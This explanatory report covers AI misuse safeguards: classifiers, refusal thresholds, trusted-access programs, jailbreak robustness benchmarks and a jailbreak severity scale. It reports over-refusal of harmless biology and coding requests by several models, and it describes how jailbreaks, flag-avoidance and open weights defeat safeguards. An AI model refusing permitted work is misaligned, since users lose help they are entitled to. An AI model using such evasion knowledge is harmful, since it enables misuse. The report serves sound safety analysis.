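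The later layers also often depend on the earlier ones. Fallback happens only if a classifier flags the request. If a company decides which accounts to review mainly by counting flags, an attacker who never triggers one won't be reviewed, so all three layers may depend on a single detector.

Filtering dangerous material out of training data is valuable partly because it fails for different reasons than other safeguards do. Disguising a request doesn't help an attacker if the model never learned the dangerous information. Reports from other users, outside researchers or the police can also alert a company to misuse that its classifiers missed.

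Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* reports that layered protections have failed in tests where attackers targeted each filter in turn. Developers therefore need to know how often a second layer stops attacks that have beaten the first, which they can't learn by testing each layer separately. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some developers and outside researchers have begun to work out how to estimate the risk that remains when safeguards are combined.

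## How do developers decide what to refuse, and how do they change it after release?

Each layer of safeguards needs a rule about which requests to stop. The rule is hardest to write for dual-use requests, because harmless and dangerous people ask for the same thing and the developer can't see their purpose. A nurse may ask how much of a toxin is dangerous in order to treat a patient, but a poisoner could ask the same question. A programmer who asks a model to check code for security flaws probably wants to fix them, but an intruder could ask for the same check in order to break in.

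In biology, beneficial and dangerous research can involve the same work. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, which scientists can't make without growing the pathogen they want to protect against. Captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, came from research that isolated toxic parts of snake venom. Anthropic worries that sophisticated attackers know about this overlap and will present dangerous work as ordinary research.

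A developer that blocks more requests helps fewer attackers but turns away more nurses and programmers. It can't avoid both mistakes, so it has to choose which to make more often, and it can choose differently for different subjects.

### Why most flagged requests are harmless

When dangerous requests are rare, even an accurate classifier can make most of its mistakes on harmless ones. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10 of every 1,000,000 requests are dangerous, and a classifier catches 99% of those and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. Per million requests, it flags an average of 9.9 dangerous ones and about 5,000 harmless ones, so only about 1 in 500 flagged requests is dangerous.

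Lowering the false-alarm rate would help much more than raising the catch rate, which would make little difference because there are only 10 dangerous requests to catch.

Five hundred false alarms for each real catch are acceptable for stopping someone from making a pathogen, but hard to justify for stopping someone from scanning a website, because the harm is much smaller.

As a developer becomes more cautious, it blocks more harmless requests for each additional dangerous one it stops. Suppose it widens the rule so that the classifier catches 99.9% of dangerous requests but wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Per million requests, it stops 0.09 more dangerous requests and about 5,000 more harmless ones, or roughly 56,000 extra false alarms for each extra catch. A developer might still accept that for biological weapons, but only if it believed that a single missed request could do enormous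 damage.

### Anthropic's four categories of cyber requests

In July 2026, Anthropic published the lines it had drawn for cyber requests to Claude Fable 5. It sorts them into four categories.

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, building or spreading malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorized attempts to break into a system), writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block for now, until Anthropic can better restrict access to users it knows to be legitimate |
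| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, analyzing logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow, so any block is probably a false alarm |

The prohibited category includes some things that defenders regularly do, such as practicing evading security software to find out whether it works. Anthropic prohibits help with this because it thinks attackers gain far more from it than defenders do. High-risk requests are part of a security professional's daily work. Whether they are legitimate depends on who is asking and whether the system's owner has agreed, and a classifier that reads only the conversation can't check either.

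The companies disagree about what to restrict. Anthropic counts taking malware apart as benign. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) lists malware analysis among the tasks for which approved defenders get looser safeguards.

Anthropic's rule on finding flaws depends on what other models can do. A flaw that only Fable 5 could find is high-risk, but once several other models can find it, Anthropic thinks it is better to let Fable 5 find and fix it too. The capability thresholds mostly use a fixed baseline, whereas this rule allows more as other models improve. The rule makes sense as a measure of what an attacker would gain, but it must be hard to apply, because the classifier often has to decide before anyone has found the flaw and learned how difficult it is to find.

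Partly because of this uncertainty, Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones get through. It calls this a safety margin, and says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin also makes some jailbreaks less serious, because a user who gets slightly past the boundary may obtain only harmless help.

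### How Anthropic revised the safeguards on Fable 5

The first revision made the safeguards stricter. Amazon researchers had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The US government learned of this and, on June 12, three days after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, placed export controls on both models that barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

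Anthropic then found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried could write the same demonstration. It judged that the researchers had reached only into the safety margin. It still worked with the government on a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Fable 5 returned on July 1.

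If Anthropic's account is right, the change caused more false alarms for programmers and blocked help that they and any attacker could get from a weaker model. It probably did more to reassure the government than to reduce the danger.

#### The August 2026 biology update

Anthropic did the opposite in biology, starting with a very broad block and then narrowing it. When it first applied its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, co-founder Jared Kaplan said the company was trying to "really narrowly target the most pernicious" misuses, according to TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. But a year later it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked. Anthropic estimated that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

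To narrow the block, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution (its written rules) to describe harmless uses in much more detail, asked internal and external experts for comments, and retrained the classifier. It then checked that the new version still generally caught harmful requests and dual-use research.

The update came out on August 7. In Anthropic's tests, it made Fable 5 pass about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model. People can now ask Fable 5 to interpret lab results, discuss symptoms or explain biology for a course, and health workers can get more help with clinical tasks.

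Anthropic kept blocking Fable 5 from answering requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design. These requests go to Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic considers less capable in biology. Anthropic acknowledges that this leaves Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development. The nurse's question about a toxin is still near the boundary between allowed and blocked requests, because it is both clinical and toxicological.

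Anthropic has described the 85% figure in two ways. In August it applied the figure to all biology-related fallbacks. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says the safeguards fire 85% less often on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Both could be roughly true if such requests made up most of the fallbacks, but a working biologist may have seen little improvement. Anthropic also gave no figure for how many dangerous requests the old and new classifiers miss, which readers would need to judge whether the narrower block is as safe.

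#### Finding flaws with Fable 5.1

Anthropic also loosened the cyber rules with Fable 5.1. Programmers can now use the model to look for flaws in source code. It still passes requests to Opus models if they involve penetration testing, writing exploits, or scanning binaries, which are compiled programs without readable source code.

Anthropic doesn't explain why it treats source code and binaries differently, but ownership may be part of the reason. For most commercial software, only the maker has the source code, while anyone who buys the program has the binary. Someone who asks a model to check source code is therefore more likely to be responsible for fixing it. This reasoning is much weaker for open-source software, whose code anyone can download.

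Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, can expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cyber safeguards. Anthropic also describes this as 60% fewer false positives, but part of the drop comes from the decision to allow searches for flaws. Suppose the old safeguards intervened 10 times and the new ones 4 times over the same number of sessions. If 4 of the 6 avoided interventions were searches for flaws, only 2 were avoided because the classifier became more accurate. Both changes help users, but allowing more also lets attackers do more.

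Anthropic also changed its monitoring after customers gave feedback on its 30-day retention rule. A new system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, will store the data in the customer's own cloud and by default leave any human review to the customer. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.1 with no data retention. Anthropic presumably can't look back through these customers' conversations for suspicious patterns, so it has to rely more on the classifiers.

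### Google's updates to Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.7 Flash

Google announced its recent changes when it released new models. It strengthened the CBRN and cyber safeguards for Gemini 3.6 Flash in July 2026, and *Introducing Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite, and 3.5 Flash Cyber* describes the model as "substantially more resistant to jailbreaks" as a result. Google also trained the model to refuse fewer beneficial requests. Three weeks later, Gemini 3.7 Flash came with "updated" safeguards in the same two domains.

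Google DeepMind reported that unjustified refusals rose slightly in two successive Gemini Flash releases. The rate rose by 0.25 percentage points from Gemini 3.5 Flash to Gemini 3.6 Flash, and by 0.84 points from Gemini 3.6 Flash to Gemini 3.7 Flash. The second increase means about eight more refusals per 1,000 borderline prompts. It isn't clear how much this matters, because neither model card includes the starting rate. An increase of 0.84 points would nearly double a rate of 1% but barely change a rate of 20%.

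The new safeguards may not have caused either increase. The figures come from general automated content-safety tests that Google ran during development, and the cards don't connect them to weapons or hacking. Gemini 3.7 Flash also didn't simply become more cautious. The same tests flagged its text answers for breaking safety policies 1.17 percentage points more often than its predecessor's, though staff who reviewed the flagged answers concluded that nearly all were false alarms or not serious.

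The cards also don't specify what Google changed, such as whether it retrained the model, added a classifier or tightened account checks. Neither card lists any kind of request that the new safeguards block but the old ones allowed, or compares how often jailbreaks worked before and after the change. Neither gives a separate figure for harmless questions about biology or security, so a virologist can't tell whether the model will still answer questions in August that it answered in June.

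Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed description of a filter would help people get around it. But Anthropic published four categories with dozens of examples for Fable 5 without revealing how its classifiers make decisions. Google could probably do something similar.

### Trusted access

A security tester and a criminal can send identical requests, which even a more precise classifier can't tell apart. Developers therefore also run trusted access programs, which loosen the safeguards for users whose identity and purpose they have checked. In 2025, Anthropic was already exempting a few users from its classifiers after manually checking that their organizations were legitimate and kept information secure. In 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic set up larger programs for cyber defense.

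The main argument for these programs is that they give defenders a head start. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window", a limited time to strengthen systems before powerful attack tools become widely available. Many defenders had also been running into high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

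| Program | Who qualifies | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing (Anthropic) | Selected organizations that protect critical software and infrastructure | Mythos models for defensive cyber work |
| Cyber Verification Program (Anthropic) | Security teams working on systems they are authorized to protect | Opus and Sonnet models with reduced cyber safeguards, with Mythos models to follow |
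| Life Sciences Verification Program (Anthropic) | Life science professionals, starting with a first group | Mythos 5.1 for professional research, with its other safeguards still on |
| Fairwind Program (Google) | Governments, operators of critical infrastructure, major technology platforms and security partners | Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber and, for vetted defenders, Gemini 4 Argon without cyber guardrails |
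| Daybreak Blue (OpenAI) | Approved defenders | General models with fewer cyber safeguards, for tasks such as code review and malware analysis |
| Daybreak Red (OpenAI) | Approved defenders with more advanced needs | Specialized cyber models, for tasks such as simulating attacks and testing exploits |

#### Anthropic

Project Glasswing began in April 2026 with about 40 organizations, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). By June it had about 200, the trade publication SC Media reported.

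In August, Anthropic began letting more defenders use Claude Mythos 5 without giving them direct access to it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest danger comes from direct access, because a user can try to steer the model toward harm. Business customers can now have Mythos 5 scan their code through Claude Security, which returns a list of flaws and suggested fixes but gives them no way to ask for an exploit. Anthropic is also working with security companies to run Mythos 5 inside their products in the same way.

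At launch, Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to a set of US organizations and said it was working with the US government to include others. Biologists have waited longer for access than security teams. In August, Anthropic had only just enrolled the first participants in its life sciences program, and other professional biologists were limited to Opus models. The delay is reasonable because defenses against a pathogen take longer to develop than a software patch.

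#### Google

In July 2026, Google started with a small pilot of Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a version of Gemini 3.5 Flash trained to find and fix flaws. The company offered it only to governments and trusted partners, who use it through CodeMender, Google's agent for repairing code.

In September, the larger Fairwind Program replaced this arrangement. Flynn (2026) reported in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* that it had more than 650 partners and a newer model, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber. Google checks each applicant's security history and record of ethical conduct. Under the rules in Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, a partner may give access only to its own security teams, must track how they use it, and can't share or resell it. Permitted work includes simulating attacks with authorization and analyzing malware.

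Google used to emphasize small, cheap models for scanning large amounts of code (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*). Adding Argon to the program gave defenders a much more capable model, and gave Google a stronger reason to vet those defenders carefully.

#### OpenAI

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 and opened it to far more people than Anthropic did with its own program. By April it was expanding to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) says the company wants to grant access using objective criteria, such as identity checks, and does not think it should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

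In August, OpenAI split access under its Daybreak program into Blue and Red tiers. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* reported how often OpenAI's models completed a set of sensitive requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together.

| Model and access | Sensitive requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, general access | 1.5% |
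| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, the previous specialized model | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95% |

Blue removes the extra safeguards around Sol, but Sol's own training still leads it to refuse nearly all of these requests. Approving someone for Red therefore matters far more than approving them for Blue. Blue could still be useful, because it is for ordinary defensive work and the test covers advanced attack techniques.

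The potential harm from misuse grew in November with GPT-6 Cyber, which outperforms Astra on most cyber tasks. Shao reports that OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in Firefox and to build working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the software on many servers. Of the Linux flaws, 588 were previously unknown. OpenAI first gave the model to a small group of Red customers and planned to extend it to the rest within weeks.

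In May, OpenAI was still blocking requests for credential theft, malware deployment and attacks on other people's systems, even from approved users at the main trusted access level.

### Is it fair?

The programs protect some people before others. O’Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, accepts that restricting access is a practical response, but objects that it favors companies that can afford compliance contracts. Those companies rely on open-source software, often maintained by volunteers who can't afford them. A flaw in one neglected project can expose every company that uses it. The volunteers may also have to handle large numbers of reports from other people's AI tools.

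Access also depends on location. A hospital in Brazil may run the same software as one in Texas, but only the Texas hospital could have applied for Mythos 5.1 at its launch. An organization also may not know it needs access until it is under attack. Alex Goller of the security company Illumio told Infosecurity Magazine that Hugging Face's responders had been unable to use frontier models during the breach that OpenAI's agents caused. He thinks Daybreak Blue solves this problem.

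One reply is that defenders can benefit without having access themselves. If a Glasswing or Daybreak member finds a flaw in Linux and the maintainers fix it, the fix is available to everyone. This is a good answer for widely used programs that members have a reason to check, but a weaker one for obscure software and for organizations that are slow to install updates.

The companies have also offered help to people with less money. Anthropic created a fund with $35 million in credits for securing open-source software, after giving $4 million in direct donations through Glasswing. OpenAI has given free security scanning to more than 1,000 open-source projects, and OpenAI's *Daybreak* advertises $1 billion in credits for defenders. Credits pay for the use of a model, though, and many volunteer maintainers lack time more than they lack software. An AI tool that suggests good patches saves them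 some time, but somebody still has to review the patches.

OpenAI's promise of objective criteria addresses the objection more directly, because an individual can apply without a large contract. But its rules are less neutral than promised. The factors OpenAI listed in June include an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which a large security vendor can show far more easily than a volunteer who maintains one small program.

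### Could access leak?

Making the programs fairer means admitting more people, so an account is more likely to be stolen or misused. Suppose each organization has a 0.1% chance per year of letting an attacker in, and the risks are independent. With 40 organizations, the chance that at least one lets an attacker in during a year is 1 − 0.999⁴⁰, or about 4%. With 650 it is about 48%, and with 2,000 it is about 86%. The 0.1% is invented, but the numbers of organizations are close to those in Glasswing at its start (40), Fairwind (650), and Daybreak, which OpenAI said had 2,000 approved organizations in September.

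Developers try to reduce the risk from each organization they approve for access. Google requires phishing-resistant logins, and OpenAI made hardware security keys mandatory for all Daybreak accounts from September 1, according to it-daily's *Access Restricted to Vetted Partners*. OpenAI also monitors use continuously and doesn't let approved customers pass their access on to their own clients. Anthropic was already paying outside firms in 2025 to watch black markets for stolen logins.

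A leaked account is also much less serious than leaked model weights, because the company can close the account. How much this helps depends on how quickly the company notices the leak. GPT-6 Cyber's results suggest that an intruder could obtain working exploits before the company closed the account. Those exploits would remain usable until software makers fixed the flaws and users installed the updates.

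Giving out results instead of direct access, as Anthropic does, would limit the damage further, since someone who stole a Claude Security login couldn't ask for an exploit. They could still submit stolen source code and receive a list of its flaws. Anthropic says the product is for code that the customer owns, but doesn't explain in its announcement how it checks this. A company that wants to fix its own software may need only the list, but a tester hired to find out whether an attack would succeed has to try one, and therefore needs direct access, which would do the most harm if it leaked.

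## How well do the safeguards hold up?

Trusted access programs cover a few thousand organizations. For everyone else, developers rely on the ordinary safeguards, which can fail in two ways. Coverage fails when a user openly asks for something dangerous and gets it, because the developer's rules allow it or the classifier doesn't recognize it. Robustness fails when the safeguards stop the open request but miss the same request in disguise. Google evaluates the two separately in its report on Gemini 4 Argon.

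### Do the safeguards cover the right requests?

Some of the best public evidence on coverage comes from BioTIER, a test by SecureBio, the nonprofit behind the Virology Capabilities Test. Fifteen specialists with PhDs wrote its 542 prompts, which fall into three tiers (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, *BioTIER*, 2026).

| Tier | Prompts | Content | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | A narrow set of the most dangerous topics | No general user |
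| Biomedical Dual-Use Research of Concern | 149 | Legitimate research that people could misuse | Verified researchers |
| Related Biology | 144 | Harmless biology, including questions close to the line | Everyone |

The researchers gave each prompt to each of 52 models ten times, without a jailbreak. A jury of three AI models decided whether each answer contained the substance of what the user had asked for, unless the developer's system had blocked the request. A partial answer with warnings counted as an answer, and a vague one that avoided the substance counted as a refusal. Nobody checked whether the answers were correct, so BioTIER measures how readily a model answers but not how useful its answers would be.

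The next table shows how many of the 398 prompts in the top two tiers the models refused. The researchers retested four of the models in July 2026.

| Developer | Model | Refused, first run | Refused, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| xAI | Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |
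| Z.ai | GLM 5.2 | 33.4% | |
| Qwen | Qwen3.7 Max | Just over 30% | |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | Below 30% | |
| Meta | Llama 3.3 70B | Below 30% | |
| Mistral | Three models | 9.1% to 10.2% | |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 5.6% | |

Anthropic's high scores seem to come mostly from its ASL-3 safeguards. Claude Opus 4, which had them, refused just over 90% of the dangerous prompts, while Claude Sonnet 4, which did not, refused 28.1%.

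Even the most cautious models had a large gap in their safeguards. One theme in the top tier, which Marshall and colleagues don't name for safety reasons, accounted for 42% to 45% of the dangerous prompts that the four best Claude models answered. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt on that theme. Ten developers would be unlikely to make the same omission by chance, so they may have started from similar lists of dangers.

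#### The cost in harmless questions

Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts. The main exceptions were Anthropic's most heavily protected models. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had the highest refusal score at 96.4%, answered only 76.3% of the harmless prompts. Most of the harmless questions it refused were borderline.

Anthropic's later models were even more restrictive. SecureBio now runs BioTIER regularly on models from the same ten developers, and its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) covers October 6 to November 5. On October 29, Claude Opus 5.5 refused about 99% of the dangerous prompts but answered only 37.3% of the harmless ones. It refused about 10 more of the 398 dangerous prompts than Sonnet 4.6 did, and about 56 more of the 144 harmless ones. Only 10 of the 24 harmless themes are borderline, so if the prompts are spread evenly across themes, Opus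 5.5 must have refused some ordinary biology too.

A week later, Opus 5.5 answered 56.7% of the harmless prompts and still refused almost all of the dangerous ones. It answered about 28 more harmless questions with almost no measured loss of safety, which suggests that much of the earlier caution had achieved very little. Anthropic had released Opus 5.5 with safeguards similar to those on Fable 5.1, whose predecessor's biology block had been narrowed in August. The company wrote in November that it had continued to reduce false alarms.

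Over the same month, xAI's Grok 4.7 went from refusing 88.5% of dangerous prompts to refusing about 80%. Most other models changed little. SecureBio traced both changes to the blocks that a company's systems apply around a model, which the company can adjust at any time without retraining. Gemini 3.1 Pro's improvement in the summer had the same cause. These blocks accounted for none of its refusals in the first run and nearly all of them in July, while its score on harmless prompts hardly changed. A model card describes the safeguards at launch, so its figures can be out of date within weeks.

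#### Disagreement over what to refuse

BioTIER scores depend on SecureBio's view of what a model should refuse. SecureBio also ran the test on Astra with its safeguards in place, and OpenAI reports that the model refused 82.9% of the dangerous prompts and answered 95.3% of the harmless ones. The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol were 66.2% and 99%. Astra did much better on OpenAI's own test of prompts about severe biological misuse, giving a safe response 99.8% of the time even without the outer safeguards, up from 94.3% for Sol.

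Much of the gap between 82.9% and 99.8% probably comes from different definitions of failure. OpenAI trains its models to give safe partial answers, but BioTIER counts a partial answer as a failure if it contains the substance of what the user requested. When SecureBio tested Sol, it noted that the answers it counted as failures varied a lot in risk. A developer could therefore get a mediocre BioTIER score and still withhold the details that matter most, but the score alone can't show whether it does.

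A model's refusal rate can also depend on the choice of prompts. *RefusalBench*, another test of biology refusals, found that Kimi K2.6 refused 91% of harmless prompts, the highest rate among the nine models that reliably refused clearly dangerous ones. On BioTIER, the same model refused fewer than 30% of dangerous prompts. The testers may have reached the model through different services, or its refusals may depend heavily on wording. Either way, a ranking based on one benchmark could be quite wrong.

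#### Cyber requests

Much of the evidence on how much cyber misuse the safeguards catch comes from the developers. In OpenAI's tests on deliberately difficult examples, the monitors around GPT-5.6 caught 94.8% of the biology cases but only 80.6% of the cyber cases. One likely reason is that attack code can look much like code for a security test. OpenAI doesn't give a false-alarm rate alongside these figures, so readers can't tell how much harmless work the monitors stopped.

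OpenAI tested Astra's safeguards, without trying to evade them, by asking for proof-of-concept exploits, which demonstrate that an attacker could use a flaw. Astra completed 2.4% of these requests with the ordinary safeguards and 92% with the looser ones for approved defenders in Daybreak Blue. The ordinary safeguards were stopping a capable model, but they were also stopping work that defenders need, because OpenAI chose the tasks to represent useful defensive work.

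### How long do they survive a deliberate attack?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures robustness partly by how long its experts need to find a jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a 40-fold difference in effort between two models released six months apart. In a talk titled *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI's Xander Davies (2025) described a similar improvement, from about 10 minutes to about 7 hours over six months. AISI still found a jailbreak in every system it tested.

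Needing seven hours to find a jailbreak is an obstacle for someone acting on impulse, but an organized group can easily afford it. If an expert charges $200 an hour, the jailbreak costs $1,400. The main security benefit of the longer search may be that the attacker triggers more alerts.

Developers guard against some kinds of misuse more than others. Davies and his colleagues took about 5 hours to jailbreak one model for a narrow category of biological misuse, but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. A model's reputation for safety is therefore a poor guide to how well it resists a particular kind of misuse.

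More capable models aren't necessarily harder to jailbreak. In the institute's data, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). The institute thinks the differences are "usually driven by how much company effort and resource" goes into the defenses, as quoted in Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. This is encouraging for developers willing to spend the money, but it also means a company can release a very capable model with weak protection.

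#### GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6

In 2026, expert testers could still break the cyber safeguards of leading models. Digital Watch reports that the institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied, including in longer tasks where the model acted as an agent.

OpenAI ran an automated search for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, using more than 700,000 hours of processor time. It tested the best one on CyberGym, a set of hacking tasks.

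| Setup | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No jailbreak, blocking switched off | 83.6% |
| Jailbreak, blocking switched off | 83.0% |
| Jailbreak, with the original safeguards | 10.0% |
| Jailbreak, after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards | 0% |

The first two rows show that the jailbreak barely reduced the model's skill, which matters because some jailbreaks make a model worse at the task. The last two rows show that OpenAI could fix the problem once it knew about it. Four private companies also attacked the safeguards for more than a month, and OpenAI fixed everything they found before launch.

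Yet the AI Security Institute broke the cyber safeguards in every round of its own testing. The 0% therefore applies to one known attack. It is probably a poor estimate of overall robustness, because the institute's results suggest that attackers still have other methods to discover.

#### Astra and its smaller relatives

OpenAI reports a much bigger improvement in the next generation. This table shows the share of a fixed set of jailbreak attempts that each model resisted without classifiers.

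| Subject of the attack | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% | 85.8% | 73.8% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% | 73.0% |
| Cyber | 59.0% | 91.5% | 79.8% | 87.5% |

The comparison puts GPT-5.6 Sol at a disadvantage, because OpenAI's automated attackers designed these prompts to beat earlier GPT models. It may also overstate Astra's robustness, because OpenAI trained Astra against one of those attackers. OpenAI partly addressed this by taking half the prompts from an attacker it had not used in training. Luna's results may also be partly due to a general tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones.

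A persistent attacker can still get past a model with a high score. If Astra resists 97.3% of attacks and each attempt is independent, the chance that it resists 25 in a row is 0.973²⁵, or about 50%. OpenAI therefore also runs a stricter test in which attackers adapt over a conversation and the model passes only if it resists every attempt. In practice, the classifiers would stop some of the 25 attempts, and repeated flags could lead OpenAI to restrict the account.

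OpenAI also attacked Astra with its full safeguards in place. Jailbreaks reported for earlier models no longer produced working exploits, but automated searches found new ones that obtained help with exploit development, and OpenAI added protections against them. Four private companies found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. They may have found less severe ones, because the criteria excluded jailbreaks that gained little prohibited help. The GPT-5.6 card includes jailbreak results from the AI Security Institute, but the safeguards section of Astra's card does not.

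#### Comparing developers by cost

In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, the AI safety research nonprofit FAR.AI estimates what an attacker would pay to find a universal jailbreak with an automated toolkit. A jailbreak counts as universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. The estimates varied more than a hundredfold between models. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the toolkit, but Grok 4.5 did not.

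GPT-5.6 Sol therefore held up against hundreds of thousands of automated prompts but not against the institute's experts. The two results are compatible because FAR.AI's toolkit recombines existing attacks, while the experts could invent new ones and had inside information about the safeguards. FAR.AI's test is probably closer to what an ordinary criminal could do, and the institute's to what a skilled and patient group could do. A model that passes only a test like FAR.AI's is protected against the more common attackers, who may not be the most dangerous.

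### Why counting jailbreaks can mislead

Jailbreaks vary in severity. One that makes a model reliably help users hack into banks is dangerous even if no other jailbreak has been found, while one that only gets the model to explain textbook material is a fault but poses little danger. In July 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating this severity, developed with its Glasswing partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale combines scores on four axes and runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical).

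| Axis | What it measures | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Output that matches experts or greatly speeds them up |
| Breadth | How many targets and kinds of attack it works on | One method that works across many tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack | The model does most of the work |
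| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could get hold of it | The jailbreak is already public |

Anthropic adds up the four scores to get a provisional level. Reviewers can raise the level, for example if nobody can fix the problem soon, but they can't lower it. A jailbreak with no capability gain is CJS-0 regardless of its other scores.

Anthropic intends each CJS level to be several times as serious as the one below. If each step means five times the harm, one CJS-4 jailbreak is as serious as 125 (5³) CJS-1 jailbreaks. A company with 60 known CJS-1 jailbreaks would then be in a better position than a company with one CJS-4 jailbreak, although a simple count would make it look 60 times worse. A count also makes developers who search hard for jailbreaks look worse, because a company that pays outsiders to report them will know of more than a company that doesn't.

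The severity of a jailbreak can change over time, even if the jailbreak itself stays the same. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw then, before any other tool could, the capability gain would have been large. Finding it today would be rated CJS-0 because every scanner can detect it.

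The scale has weaknesses too. A jailbreak known only to a trusted reporter scores zero for discoverability, but a single leak could quickly change that. The baseline for capability gain includes what other public models can do, so one developer's poor safeguards make another developer's jailbreaks look less severe. Anthropic also has an interest in how jailbreaks are graded. Its account of the jailbreak that led to Fable 5's suspension implies a score at or near zero for capability gain. Anthropic may well be right about that case, but its interest in the result is a reason for someone other than the developer to assign the scores.

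The draft covers only cyber misuse. A biological version would need different axes, or at least different weights, because an attacker with the right answers still has months of laboratory work to do.

### What reports of real misuse can show

Besides inviting people to attack their safeguards in tests, developers disclose some of the real misuse they detect. In November 2025, Anthropic announced that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code in a spying campaign against about thirty organizations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September, banned the accounts and warned the targets. The safeguards on individual requests had failed to stop the campaign, and account monitoring caught it too late for some of the victims.

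A case like this shows that capable attackers are trying and that a company can catch some of them, but not how many it misses. If a developer bans 100 accounts for serious misuse, it may have caught 90% of about 111 attackers or 10% of 1,000. More bans the next year could mean better detection, more attackers, or a broader definition of misuse.

A company with two independent ways of finding attackers could roughly estimate how many it misses. Suppose its classifiers identify 80 malicious accounts, outsiders report 20, and 10 accounts are on both lists. The classifiers found half of the accounts that outsiders reported, so they may have found about half of all malicious accounts. That would make the total about 160. The two methods together found 90, so about 70 would be undetected. This estimate would be too low if both methods tended to catch the same careless people, which seems likely,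 but it would still be more informative than a count of bans.

The same uncertainty affects the tests. OpenAI builds its monitor tests partly from real conversations its investigators have found, and adds artificial examples of behavior it has not seen in real use. Nobody may have tried those things, or someone may have tried them in a way the monitors didn't detect. The real examples can't include any misuse that the company missed.

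### Why public weights undo most of this

Most of these safeguards depend on the developer running the model. Anyone who downloads published weights can run the model without classifiers or account monitoring and train away its refusals.

Open-weight models also tend to start with weaker refusals. The best of them on BioTIER, OpenAI's GPT-oss 120B, refused 47.1% of the dangerous prompts. Davies found open-weight models about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, May 2026) reported that low-skill attackers got past the safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 98% to 100% of tests across CBRN, cyberattacks and terrorism. A public jailbreak for the previous DeepSeek model still worked unchanged. OpenAI's tests of old jailbreaks are meant to catch this kind of failure.

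One permissive model is enough to get answers to most dangerous prompts. Marshall and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of 398, and that adding five more models raised the total only to 388. By contrast, someone limited to the four closed models in the July rerun would have got answers to about 60% of the prompts, and Claude Opus 4.8 would have added no answers beyond those from the other three.

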